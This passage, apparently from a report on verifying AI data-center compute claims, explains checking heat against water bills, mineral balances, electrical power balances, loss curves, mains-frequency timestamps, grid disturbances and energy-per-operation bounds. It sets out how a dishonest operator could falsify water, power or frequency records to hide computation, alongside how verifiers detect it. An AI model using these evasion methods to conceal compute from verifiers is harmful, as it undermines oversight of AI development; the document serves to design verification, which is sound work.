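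## Checking claimed heat against water use

Many data centers remove heat by evaporating water, which the operator must replace. A water utility usually supplies and meters this water. A verifier can therefore convert a claimed heat load into a volume of water and compare it with a bill issued by the utility rather than the operator.

### How a cooling tower turns heat into vapor

Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes the path of the water through an ordinary open tower:

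1. Warm water from the building enters at the top, where nozzles spray it downward.
2. Fans draw outdoor air up through the falling water.
3. A little of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the air leaves warmer and more humid than it came in.
4. The cooled water collects at the bottom, and pumps return it to the building.

Evaporating a kilogram of water at about 30 °C absorbs 2.43 million joules, known as its latent heat. If evaporation alone removed 100 megawatts, the towers would lose

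evaporation = heat ÷ latent heat = 100,000,000 ÷ 2,430,000 ≈ 41 kg per second

or about 3,550 cubic meters a day. That is less than 2 percent of the 2,390 kilograms a second that circulate in the 100-megawatt example above. Put another way, each kilowatt-hour of heat evaporates about 1.5 liters.

The heat in this formula is all the heat that reaches the tower, which can be more than the IT load. The chillers in the previous section's example would add 16.7 megawatts, so the towers would evaporate a sixth more water than for the IT load alone.

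### The water balance and cycles of concentration

Evaporation leaves dissolved minerals behind. They would eventually coat the equipment with scale, so the operator drains off some of the concentrated water, called blowdown, and replaces it. The moving air also carries away a few droplets, called drift. The water supplied to the tower, or makeup, has to cover all three losses:

makeup = evaporation + blowdown + drift

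The version in EPA's *WaterSense at Work Section 6.3 Cooling Towers* (2012), guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, also includes leaks and overflows.

Engineers describe how salty they let the water become by its cycles of concentration, C, which is the mineral concentration in the tower divided by that in the makeup. Minerals arrive with the makeup and leave only in blowdown and drift. Once the tower is running steadily they leave as fast as they arrive, so makeup must equal C times blowdown and drift together. Combining this with the water balance gives

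blowdown + drift = evaporation ÷ (C − 1)

makeup = evaporation × C ÷ (C − 1)

Drift is tiny. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, put it at 0.01 percent of the circulating water, or some 20 cubic meters a day in the example. The choice of C matters much more:

| Cycles of concentration | Blowdown and drift (m³ a day) | Makeup (m³ a day) | Makeup per kWh of IT energy |
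|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,550 | 7,100 | 2.96 liters |
| 4 | 1,180 | 4,730 | 1.97 liters |
| 9 | 440 | 3,990 | 1.66 liters |

All three rows describe the same 100 megawatts. A verifier who knows only that a site took in 4,730 cubic meters could attribute that intake to 67 megawatts at two cycles or 119 megawatts at nine. Both cycle counts are realistic. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10* gives two to four cycles as the range for many systems, while Zhang and colleagues assume nine in their model of modern data centers.

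### Correcting for the weather

The table assumes that all the heat leaves by evaporation, but some of it warms the air instead. This share is large on a cold day and negative on a hot, dry day, when the incoming air is warmer than the water and heats it. The tower then has to evaporate enough water to remove the air's heat as well as the building's.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the evaporation from the air. They add the rejected heat to the energy of the incoming air, assume that the air leaves completely saturated, find its new temperature, and work out how much more vapor it now holds. The figures below apply their method to 100 megawatts of heat, with each kilogram of air carrying off 40,000 joules:

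| Outdoor air | Heat removed by evaporation | Evaporation (m³ a day) | Makeup at C = 4 (m³ a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C, 80% humidity | 61% | 2,150 | 2,870 |
| 20 °C, 50% humidity | 82% | 2,910 | 3,880 |
| 40 °C, 15% humidity | 120% | 4,270 | 5,690 |

A verifier who ignored the weather would conclude that the site was running at 61 megawatts on the cold day and 120 on the hot one. Fan speed matters less, since halving the airflow on the cold day raises the evaporative share only from 61 to about 66 percent.

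To estimate heat from the water supply, the verifier runs the calculation backward:

heat rejected = makeup × (C − 1) ÷ C × latent heat ÷ evaporative share

Suppose the errors are 2 percent for the water meter, 5 percent for the evaporative share, and 10 percent for C. The error in C changes the heat estimate by 3.3 percent at four cycles and by 10 percent at two. The combined error at four cycles is about 6.3 percent. With a threshold of 2.6 standard deviations, the verifier could flag a discrepancy of about 16 megawatts, compared with 7.3 for the coolant measurements in the previous section. The water check is less sensitive, but its main input comes from a meter that doesn't belong to the data center's operator.

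The check also works poorly over short periods. Masanet notes that some operators store water on site to reduce their peak demand, so a site may draw little from the utility on the afternoon when its towers evaporate the most. Comparing totals over several days avoids most of this problem.

### Salt in the discharged water

An operator who can't change the water bill can still lie about C, the cycles of concentration. Suppose a site rejects 100 megawatts by evaporation at four cycles, and the utility bills it for 4,730 cubic meters of water a day. The operator claims 80 megawatts, which would evaporate only 2,840 cubic meters a day, and reports the other 1,890 as blowdown. Those figures imply 2.5 cycles.

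Measurements of the discharged water would contradict this. Dissolved minerals make water conduct electricity, and the Department of Energy advises operators to check C by dividing the conductivity of the blowdown by that of the makeup. If the supply measures 500 microsiemens per centimeter, blowdown at 2.5 cycles should measure about 1,250, but an inspector who took a sample would find 2,000. A meter on the sewer connection would also show 1,180 cubic meters a day, not the 1,890 the operator reported.

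Diluting the discharge with tap water doesn't help the operator. Getting the conductivity down to 1,250 would take another 1,180 cubic meters a day and raise billed water use to about 5,920 cubic meters. At 2.5 cycles, that again implies 3,550 cubic meters of evaporation, and so 100 megawatts of heat. For dilution to work, the water would have to come from a source the verifier doesn't know about, such as a private well.

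The salt balance can also expose an operator that overstates its power use. If chips that drew 13 megawatts are no longer in the building, the towers evaporate less water, and the operator might make up the difference by pouring about 600 cubic meters a day onto the surrounding land. The water bill would then match a 100-megawatt load, but 13 percent of the minerals in the supply water would never reach the sewer.

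Conductivity is an approximate measure of salt. Treatment chemicals also raise conductivity, softening equipment changes which minerals are present, and calcium can settle out as scale. The supply's mineral content may vary too, especially if the site mixes tap water with recycled wastewater. The verifier therefore needs samples of both the supply and the discharge from the same period, ideally tested for several minerals.

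### Published WUE figures

Without site measurements, a verifier might compare a reported WUE with those of similar data centers. WUE varies widely even for one type of cooling. Zhang and colleagues modeled liquid-cooled racks with evaporative towers in 57 cities across 19 climate zones and found annual WUEs from 0.38 to 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour. Data centers in hot, dry places use the most water. The highest values exceed the 1.66 liters in the nine-cycle row above because hot air adds heat to the water, as do chillers where the racks need cold water. At three cycles instead of nine, the same towers would take in a third more water.

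Control settings affect water use as much as climate does. Many coolers can run without water and spray only when the air is warm. When Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature threshold for spraying from 1 °C to 20 °C, the median WUE fell by 70 percent.

Reported averages for large operators are near the bottom of the modeled range. *Inside Microsoft's two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* (Priest and Solomon, 2026) gives 0.27 for Microsoft in 2025, down from 2.3 for its first generation of data centers. Amazon's *2025 Year in Review* gives 0.12. The average for the United States as a whole was 0.36 in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), as quoted in Brand and To's *In Hot Water*.

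| Cooling or fleet | Liters per kWh of IT energy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative, spraying above 1 °C | 0.38 to 2.63, median 1.21 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Evaporative, spraying above 20 °C | Median 0.37 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Evaporative, spraying above 30 °C | Median 0.03 | Zhang and colleagues |
| US average, 2023 | 0.36 | Shehabi and colleagues |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 0.27 | Priest and Solomon |
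| Amazon, 2025 | 0.12 | Amazon |
| Dry coolers | Close to 0 | Masanet |

These averages are no use for testing an individual site, because they combine dry-cooled buildings in Ireland with wet-cooled ones in Arizona. They may also measure different things, since some operators count all the water they take in, while others subtract what they return to the sewer. At four cycles, the first method gives a figure a third higher than the second. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a study funded by Amazon's cloud business, found that seven of the twenty largest operators publish no WUE and that the rest use a mixture of both methods, sometimes without saying which.

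Water use per kilowatt-hour depends heavily on whether it counts water taken in or water consumed. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) reports that the company took in 13,266 million liters in its 2025 financial year, returned 5,096 million and consumed the remaining 8,170 million. Dividing by all the electricity Microsoft used gives 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour taken in and 0.22 consumed, with offices included in both figures. Microsoft estimates some of its volumes, and it revised its totals for every earlier year after finding water that it had not previously counted, so a verifier should expect honest operators to correct their records too.

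A sudden fall in water use can also have an innocent cause. Techzine's *Amazon says its data centers use significantly less water than its competitors* reports that Amazon cut annual water use in Northern Virginia by 42 percent by using water only when the outdoor air is above about 29 °C. On a water bill, this would look much like the loss of two fifths of the computers. Priest and Solomon say that Microsoft regularly compares each site's water use with the amount expected from its design and the current weather to find faults. These audits would be valuable to a verifier, who needs the same prediction.

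### Water bills and discharge permits

Microsoft gets more than 99 percent of its water from outside suppliers and sends almost all of its discharge to municipal treatment plants, so independent records of both flows should exist for a company like this. Large sites that use evaporative cooling are also hard for a utility to overlook. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that peak demand at one such site can exceed a million gallons (3,800 cubic meters) a day and may reach eight million at some planned sites.

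But the verifier has to find every water supply. Koomey and Schmidt (2026), in *An empirical assessment of data center sites using reclaimed municipal wastewater*, counted 24 Amazon sites that cool with treated wastewater, which utilities often pipe and bill separately. At Microsoft's sites in Singapore, 99 percent of the water is recycled or otherwise unfit for drinking, so the drinking-water bill would cover only about 1 percent of the water used. Rainwater matters much less. Microsoft expects to collect up to 1.5 million liters a year at its new sites in Quebec, enough to supply the cooling towers in the 100-megawatt example for less than eight hours.

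Most water bills are also too infrequent to reveal a short violation. If an operator hid a 25-megawatt training run that lasted a week, it would raise the month's average heat by less than 6 megawatts, which is within the method's error. Annual figures are even less sensitive. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million gallons of water in 2021. If all of it went to cooling towers in mild weather, the towers rejected an average of 63 megawatts of heat at two cycles of concentration or 112 at nine.

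The city sued to keep even that annual figure from *The Oregonian*, a newspaper, on the grounds that it was Google's trade secret, and released it only in December 2022. Operators have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a competitor could use the water figures to estimate a site's power, just as a verifier would. Google now publishes annual water use by data center location, and Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) introduces figures for each metropolitan area. A metropolitan total can still cover several sites, so an agreement would need utilities to send meter readings directly to the verifier.

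Discharge permits could also provide limits on volume, temperature and chemistry, along with test results. But a permitted maximum shows only what a site is allowed to discharge, and in the United States the operator generally takes the samples itself. The rules also vary by location. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) explains that federal agencies oversee U.S. wastewater quality, while each state makes its own rules about water consumption.

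### Sites that use almost no water

All of these checks depend on evaporation. A dry cooler blows outdoor air over sealed pipes, like a car radiator, and uses no water once the pipes are full. Masanet estimates that initially filling a chilled-water loop at a 100-megawatt site takes roughly half a million to 1.5 million liters, less than a third of what evaporative towers for a site that size would need every day. After that, water use would be about the same whether the machines drew 10 megawatts or 100.

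Operators often describe such sites as "closed-loop", but these sites can still consume water. The liquid that touches the servers may circulate in a sealed loop while a tower outside sprays water over the pipes. Some dry coolers also spray water into the incoming air on hot days. The verifier has to know what the outdoor equipment does before drawing conclusions from a low water bill.

New AI chips make dry cooling easier because they tolerate warmer water. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if water entered the racks at 45 °C, dry coolers could work without chillers almost all year on 77 percent of the world's land. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips can accept water at that temperature. In about three quarters of the cases they modeled, dry cooling also had a slightly lower PUE than towers whose spray pumps ran continuously. An operator can therefore choose a waterless design for ordinary economic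 reasons.

No one appears to have published the share of new AI data centers that use these designs, but the largest companies are moving toward them. In 2024 Microsoft introduced a design for AI that uses no water for cooling once it is running, and Priest and Solomon class about 90 percent of the company's own data centers as low- or zero-water. Google says it chooses air cooling or recycled water where local supplies are at high risk. HotHardware's *Microsoft says new AI hubs slash water use to restaurant levels* reports a claim by Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella that the company's newest AI sites each use as much water in a year as one restaurant. His example was Fairwater, in Wisconsin. Epoch AI at first misidentified that site's cooling as evaporative. It could have caught the mistake from a water bill, because 1.5 gigawatts of evaporative cooling at four cycles would need about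 70,000 cubic meters a day, but it could not have worked out the site's power use that way.

Many other sites use water for only part of the year, so the water test cannot check their claimed heat the rest of the time. Microsoft's air-cooled buildings need water only when the outdoor temperature is above 29.4 °C, which is less than 5 percent of the time in Dublin, about 10 percent in Virginia and up to 40 percent in Phoenix.

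If cooling equipment can run either wet or dry, a cheating operator can also lower the water bill while the computers keep working, by turning off the sprays and running the fans harder. Electricity metering leaves no equivalent option. The water bill would be accurate, and only the higher fan power or an inspection of the controls would reveal the change. The operator has the least room to do this on the hottest days, when dry air may not be able to carry the full heat load, so a verifier should compare water use with claimed power on those days.

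## Checking electricity records against circuit laws and the grid

A site that uses no water still needs electricity, which can be measured more accurately than heat or water, to within about 0.5 percent with a good meter. The operator's electrical readings must obey circuit laws at every moment, and some must also match what others recorded elsewhere on the same grid.

### The power balance

Wires and transformers store almost no energy, so the power entering a site must equal the power that its equipment uses or loses:

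grid supply = computing + cooling + other equipment + losses

Generators and discharging batteries add to the left side, and charging batteries add to the right.

Suppose the revenue meter at a site reads 100 megawatts. The operator's branch meters show 80 megawatts for computing and 12 for cooling, and its engineers calculate losses of 3 megawatts. That leaves 5 megawatts unexplained. If each meter has an independent error of 0.5 percent, the errors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.06 megawatts, which combine to 0.64 megawatts, about an eighth of the gap.

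The loss figure is less certain than the meter readings. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, put distribution losses at 2 to 3 percent of the energy a site imports, and losses in the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) at another 2 to 4 percent. At this site, those ranges imply total losses of 3.6 to 6.3 megawatts. The highest figure would leave only 1.7 megawatts unexplained, which is at the usual threshold of 2.6 standard deviations. Older equipment may lose far more. *A Complete Model for Modular Simulation of Data Centre Power Load* (2018) gives losses of up to 15 percent at peak.

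The gap could also come from equipment that the operator forgot to list. *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (Haggi and Morankar, 2026) includes lighting, security, controls and communications in its model of a large AI campus. Lighting alone probably wouldn't draw five megawatts, but a verifier should have the operator meter these loads instead of guessing.

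A dishonest operator could close the gap by adding the 5 megawatts to another column. If it reports 17 megawatts of cooling instead of 12, the pump, chiller and weather checks may expose the change. If it reports 8 megawatts of losses, the verifier can compare that figure with the equipment's loss curve.

Clock errors can create a false gap between the main meter's reading and the sum of the branch readings. Mughees and colleagues note that a training run can take a facility from near full power toward an idle level of 20 to 25 percent within seconds. If the main and branch meters' clocks differ by two seconds, the false gap could reach tens of megawatts during such a drop. Averaging the readings over several minutes removes most of this error.

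The balance shows that power is missing but not which branch's readings are wrong. To find that branch, the verifier could predict each branch's power draw from the work its machines did. *Power Modeling for Effective Datacenter Planning and Compute Management* (2021) describes models that predict the power draw of each power distribution unit from CPU usage every five minutes. One type retrains daily, but a verifier would have to freeze the model after an inspection so that it did not learn from false readings. AI halls would also need models based on GPU usage, since the published ones use CPU usage.

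### Loss curves

Losses do not rise in proportion to load. A transformer uses a nearly constant amount of power to magnetize its iron core, even when nothing downstream is running. Current also heats its windings, and this loss grows with the square of the current:

transformer loss = fixed loss + constant × load²

*A Complete Model for Modular Simulation of Data Centre Power Load* uses the same form for power distribution units. It models UPS loss as a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the load, so efficiency is poor at low load and levels off as the load rises.

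The 3 megawatts of losses in the example might consist of 1.2 in transformers and distribution, of which 0.4 is fixed, and 1.8 in the UPS, of which 0.6 is fixed. If the load on the whole site falls in proportion, the losses change as follows:

| Computing load | Transformers and distribution | UPS | Total loss | UPS efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 1.20 MW | 1.80 MW | 3.00 MW | 97.8% |
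| 40 MW | 0.60 MW | 1.20 MW | 1.80 MW | 97.1% |
| 8 MW | 0.41 MW | 0.72 MW | 1.13 MW | 91.7% |

A forger who multiplies every power column by 0.8 also shrinks the fixed losses, from 1 megawatt to 0.8. To detect this, the verifier plots losses against load over several weeks and extends the curve to zero load. Percentage errors in the meters mostly change the slope of this curve and barely affect where it meets the axis, so the test works even if the meters are poorly calibrated. But it needs a wide range of loads. If the site always runs between 90 and 100 megawatts, the verifier cannot reliably extend the curve to zero, and inspectors would have to read the meters while the computers are off. A forger who knows the loss curve can also evade the test by recalculating the losses for the false load.

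The verifier would do better to take the curve from factory test results for the installed units. Efficiency rules can't supply it, because US standards for transformers apply only at 35 percent load, below the level at which most data-center distribution units are designed to run (ASHRAE, 2022).

The operator may also change the losses by switching the UPS to another mode. In double-conversion mode, the UPS converts all incoming alternating current to direct current and back. *Steady-State Equivalent Circuit Model for Data Center Loads* (2026) models a mode that connects the load directly to the grid, and it neglects the UPS's conversion losses. At the example site, switching to that mode could cut losses by up to 1.8 megawatts with no change in the computing, so the verifier needs a record of each mode change.

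The power supplies in each rack lose 4 to 6 percent and the voltage regulators beside the processors lose 8 to 12 percent, according to Mughees and colleagues. These losses count as part of the IT load. A careless forger might fabricate server readings and add them up to get the rack's total, which would imply that the power supplies lose nothing.

### Voltage, current and power factor

Electricity meters usually log several quantities that depend on one another. On a three-phase circuit, the kind that supplies large equipment,

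power = √3 × voltage × current × power factor

The power factor is the share of the voltage-current product that does useful work. It cannot exceed 1, and modern computer power supplies keep it close to 1. A three-phase, 480-volt circuit carrying 1,000 amperes at a power factor of 0.98 delivers 815 kilowatts. If a forger lowers the recorded power to 652 kilowatts but leaves voltage and current alone, the implied power factor is 0.78. A power-factor column that still shows 0.98 would be inconsistent with the other readings, and one changed to 0.78 would be unusually low for modern power supplies.

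Voltage and current should also move in opposite directions over short periods. A computer's power supply draws the power its chips need, so when the voltage drops by 2 percent, the current rises by about 2 percent. A forger who generates plausible voltages and currents separately will miss this relation. Voltages on circuits fed from the same transformer should move together, because a dip upstream affects them all.

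The motors in pumps and fans draw more reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work, and their demand for it rises when the voltage sags. Real and reactive power each add up across branches, but power factors do not, so the site's power factor is not a simple average of the branch values. A spreadsheet that averages them contains an error that would not appear in genuine meter readings. Many meters also keep a running total of energy, which must rise by exactly the amount that the power readings imply.

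Electric utilities use similar checks against hackers who feed false readings into their networks. *Threat Landscape for Smart Grid Systems* (2021) says that checking reports against the laws of physics can detect simple false data, and it cites a model that uses more electrical features and has a better chance of detecting realistic false data. But a data-center operator who scales reported power and current by the same factor and leaves voltage and power factor unchanged will satisfy every relation in this subsection.

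### Mains frequency as a time stamp

The circuit checks don't test when the readings were taken, so last March's records would pass them. Mains frequency can date a log. All the large generators on a synchronous grid turn in step, so the frequency is almost identical everywhere on that grid. It is nominally 50 hertz in much of the world and 60 in North America, but it falls slightly when demand exceeds generation and rises when the reverse is true, and nobody can predict these small movements in detail.

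Forensic scientists use changes in the grid's frequency to date sound recordings, which often pick up a faint hum from the mains. Grigoras's *Digital audio recording analysis* gave an early account of this method, known as the electric network frequency criterion, and compared the frequency in three Romanian cities to confirm that it was consistent over distance. *The Electric Network Frequency (ENF)* confirms that the method works in mainland Britain and describes software that London's Metropolitan Police used to match recordings to a database.

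A data center is an easier case than a recording, because its meters may log the frequency directly. The verifier runs a recorder elsewhere on the same grid and compares the two series at the claimed time:

correlation = Σ(a − mean of a)(b − mean of b) ÷ √[Σ(a − mean of a)² × Σ(b − mean of b)²]

Here *a* is the logged frequency and *b* is the reference. A value near 1 means the two rose and fell together. If the value is low, the verifier can slide the log along the reference to see whether it matches another date.

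Short stretches are not distinctive enough. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, cut random pieces from a record of the Central China Grid, added noise, and counted how often a search found the right time to within 10 seconds:

| Length of piece | Length of reference searched | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 hour | About 50% |
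| 5 minutes | Up to about 3 weeks | About 90% |
| 8 minutes or more | 1,000 times the piece | 100% |
| 32 minutes | 23 days | 100% |

These tests used noise about 300 times as powerful as the mains signal to imitate a faint hum on a recording. A meter wired to the supply would do much better.

Hua and colleagues also counted similar-looking segments without any noise. For a 10-minute piece, a one-week reference contained about 1,000 segments that correlated with it at 0.8 or higher, and about 30 at 0.99 or higher. A week has about 600,000 possible starting seconds, so a wrong time chosen at random would reach 0.8 about once in 600 tries and 0.99 about once in 20,000. Someone verifying a data center's log already has a claimed time to test and usually has far more than 10 minutes of data. A false log for one day would have to match through all 144 of its 10-minute stretches.

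The log doesn't need very frequent readings. Hua and colleagues recommend one every 1 to 5 seconds, and found that spacing readings 20 seconds apart reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent in one test of 5-minute segments. The precision of each reading matters more, because the frequency usually stays within a few hundredths of a hertz of its nominal value, and a log rounded to the nearest tenth would be useless. For comparison, *Determination of Time of Recording With Electric Network Frequency (ENF)* (Huijbrechtse and Geradts, 2009) describes a database that differed from a Swiss grid company's measurements by less than 0.002 hertz.

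The method can also help a verifier avoid mistaking an honest operator's clock error for fabrication. Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, recovered unknown recording times to within about a second using a 24-hour reference. They could extract a usable signal from only 38 percent of their audio recordings, but for those recordings the match score perfectly separated true time stamps from false ones. If a data center's log fits the reference perfectly after a shift of 40 seconds, its clock was probably set wrong, and the verifier can correct the other checks for the shift.

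Wyton and Rehman note that Britain and continental Europe have public frequency records, while access to US records is restricted and China publishes none. But a verifier can record its own reference from an ordinary wall socket on the same grid, for instance in an embassy. The recorder has to be running during the period being checked, because the frequency can't be measured afterwards.

A frequency match is good evidence against transplanted records and simulated logs, but not against edited ones. An operator can keep the genuine frequency column and change only the power, or copy the genuine frequency from its own meters into otherwise invented records. Wyton and Rehman exclude the equivalent attack, in which someone splices a genuine mains signal from the right time into a fake video. Since the frequency is unpredictable, a match shows that the forger couldn't have finished the record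 in advance. Requiring operators to submit logs within minutes would leave them little time to fabricate the rest.

The verifier should use meters upstream of the UPS. A double-conversion UPS generates its own alternating current, which may follow the grid's frequency closely, follow it with some smoothing, or stay almost exactly at 60 hertz. Genuine readings from downstream may therefore fail to match the grid's frequency.

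### Recorded grid disturbances

Large disturbances provide more obvious time marks. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused a short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. The line's automatic switches kept trying to reconnect it, which produced six faults in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-center load disconnected from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) gives the time of each fault to the millisecond in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Each fault cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds.

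About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at the third fault, at 7:00:39 p.m., 16 seconds after the first. Many of the data centers had controls that counted voltage dips and switched the site to backup power after three within a minute. Those sites stayed on backup until someone switched them back, which took hours. The loss of demand pushed the grid's frequency up to 60.047 hertz, and it took about four minutes to return to 60.

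A genuine log from one of these sites must show grid power falling at that moment while the computers kept running. It should also show batteries discharging and generators starting and burning fuel. The details depend on the equipment. According to NERC, a UPS with batteries usually returns to the grid soon after a single dip, while a rotary UPS, which uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, typically stays off the grid until someone reconnects it manually. If a log shows a site with a rotary UPS transferring its load and returning to the grid within seconds, that would need an explanation.

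The drop also gives the verifier an independent measurement of the load. If instruments at the utility's substation show that a site's demand fell by 100 megawatts, the operator can't credibly claim that it had been using only 80. This check requires a substation record for that site alone, because one event can cut load in many places. The load lost in the 2024 event came from roughly 60 connection points.

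Such events have become larger. PJM, the region's grid operator, lists a similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts on February 17, 2025, and one of about 3,800 megawatts on July 22, 2026. In the 2026 event, 2,970 megawatts of load disconnected after a line failed at 7:56 a.m., and the resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Mughees and colleagues report a peak frequency of 60.092 hertz. They also count 26 events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025 in which more than 100 megawatts of computing load disconnected.

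A verifier should expect sites to react differently. In the Texas events, load fell by about 17 to 95 percent, and a site on an unaffected line may have no voltage dip. But the frequency change reaches the whole synchronous grid, so a detailed frequency log from anywhere on the eastern US grid should show the rise to about 60.047 hertz. A meter that records one voltage reading a minute would probably miss a 60-millisecond dip, even at the site next to the fault.

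Power Magazine observes that the effects of a load drop on the grid do not register as a problem in a data center's own event log. The verifier therefore needs the raw meter readings, since a list of alarms might omit the disturbance.

The utility's revenue meter also records only the total energy used in each interval. If a site runs at 100 megawatts for half an hour and 60 for the other half, an hourly meter records the same total as for a steady 80. The power balance can still show whether the hour's energy is right, but the operator can rearrange the reported load within the hour without contradicting the meter. Batteries can also flatten the load before it reaches the grid, which matters more when the verifier is trying to identify the type of work from its load curve.

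### Sites that generate their own power

Some data centers generate much of their own electricity. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation dedicated to data centers. In its case study of the AI company Anthropic, on-site gas supplies about a quarter of the power at the company's contracted sites. At such a site the revenue meter covers only the imported power, or none at all, so the verifier has to estimate the rest from fuel:

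fuel energy = electricity generated ÷ generator efficiency

A simple-cycle gas turbine might convert 35 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant, which also uses the exhaust heat to run a steam turbine, might convert 55 percent. Generating 100 megawatts for a day would take about 6,860 megawatt-hours of gas in the simple-cycle turbine and 4,360 in the combined-cycle plant. A day's gas bill for 6,860 megawatt-hours is therefore consistent with 100 megawatts from simple-cycle turbines or 157 from a combined-cycle plant. In the Anthropic case study, simple-cycle turbines and engines make up 80 percent of the on-site capacity.

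Even when the verifier knows the equipment, the fuel check is less precise than the electrical one. With errors of 1 percent in the gas meter and 3 percent in the efficiency, the combined error is 3.2 megawatts at a 100-megawatt site, and the usual threshold is about 8 megawatts. Efficiency also falls when a turbine runs below full power. An operator that burned 6,860 megawatt-hours of gas in a day could claim an output of only 80 megawatts and explain the implied efficiency of 28 percent by saying that it ran too many turbines at low power. To check this, the verifier would need the output and running hours of each turbine, or thermal images like those from Memphis showing which ones were hot.

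Gas bills usually include the heat that could be recovered by condensing the water vapor in the exhaust, but turbine makers usually leave it out when they quote an efficiency. For natural gas the difference is about 11 percent, so a verifier who mixed the two conventions could accuse an honest operator of hiding more than 10 megawatts.

A site disconnected from the grid also has no outside frequency to match. Huijbrechtse and Geradts suggest that generators may leave their own frequency patterns, but the operator would hold the only record. The frequency can still be compared with the site's load, because a small group of generators slows noticeably when demand rises. Mughees and colleagues give the initial rate of change as

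rate of frequency change = −(added load × nominal frequency) ÷ (2 × inertia constant × generator capacity)

The inertia constant is the energy stored in the spinning machines divided by their capacity, and is typically a few seconds. If 130 megavolt-amperes of generators with a constant of 4 seconds take on an extra 10 megawatts, the frequency starts to fall by about 0.58 hertz per second until the controls add fuel. An operator that removes the 10-megawatt jump from the power column therefore has to remove the dip from the frequency column too. On a large grid, the same jump would be indistinguishable from other customers' load changes. The check also loses much of its value if batteries absorb the jump before the turbines respond, as in the design that Haggi and Morankar propose to protect turbines from sudden swings in AI workloads.

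## How much computation an energy total can rule out

Even if an electricity record passes the checks above and is genuine, the verifier still has to work out whether the facility did the declared amount of computation and no more. Every arithmetic operation on a chip takes energy, so an energy total limits the number of operations, but only loosely, because the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much undeclared work an operator could hide from a perfectly accurate meter. In their worst case, a chip does almost three hidden operations for every declared one.

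### Energy per operation

A chip's power draw is approximately

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power the chip draws whether or not it is computing, including power for leakage current and idle memory. Energy per operation is usually given in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A power meter cannot distinguish a chip that does 200 trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each from one that does 100 trillion at 2 pJ, because both use 200 watts for arithmetic.

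The operator controls most of what determines the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use:

| Factor | Why it changes the energy | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need larger circuits | 13.5 |
| Data values | Circuits use energy when bits flip, and zeros flip few | 1.88 |
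| Memory use | Fetching data from more distant memory costs more | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 (assumed) |

Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much, for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible. Memory use had little effect in matrix multiplication, which does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches, but could matter far more in other programs.

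The voltage figure is an estimate because the researchers could not fix the chip's clock speed on the computing cluster, and the voltage a chip needs depends on that speed. Tests of newer chips suggest that clock speed matters. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication on Nvidia's H100 and H200 sped up substantially as the power limit rose from 200 to 400 watts, but by only about 10 percent with each step between 500 and 700 watts. An operator could get more operations from each joule by running its chips below full power.

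### The energy cap and the capacity cap

The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared, but only a range for what each one cost. To avoid accusing an honest operator, it has to allow for the most energy that the declared work could have used:

highest honest total = highest cost × declared operations + highest overhead

A cheating operator keeps the declared work and the overhead as cheap as possible, and spends the difference on hidden work:

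cheating total = lowest cost × declared operations + lowest overhead + hidden cost × hidden operations

The meter raises no alarm as long as the cheating total stays at or below the highest honest total. Solving for the hidden operations gives the energy cap:

hidden operations ≤ [(highest cost − lowest cost) × declared operations + (highest overhead − lowest overhead)] ÷ hidden cost

The first term in the brackets is the verifier's uncertainty about the declared work, which grows with the amount declared. The second is the uncertainty about the overhead. Dividing the spare joules by the least energy a hidden operation could use gives the maximum number of hidden operations.

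The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes up a fraction *h* of the chip's capacity, the capacity cap is

hidden operations ≤ (1 − h) × length of the period × peak rate for hidden work

Kimpson and colleagues define β (beta) as the largest number of hidden operations that the meter cannot exclude, divided by the number of operations that the chip could do in the same period at its peak rate in the declared format. Dividing both caps by that capacity gives

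energy cap = h × (highest cost − lowest cost) ÷ hidden cost + overhead range ÷ (hidden cost × declared-format peak rate)

capacity cap = (1 − h) × (peak rate for hidden work ÷ peak rate for declared work)

with the overhead range in watts. β is the smaller of the two. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work. NVIDIA gives the A100's peak as 312 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers, so the ratio in the capacity cap is 2. It could be higher on newer chips, since the company's B200 systems also offer a 4-bit format that is twice as fast as their 8-bit one.

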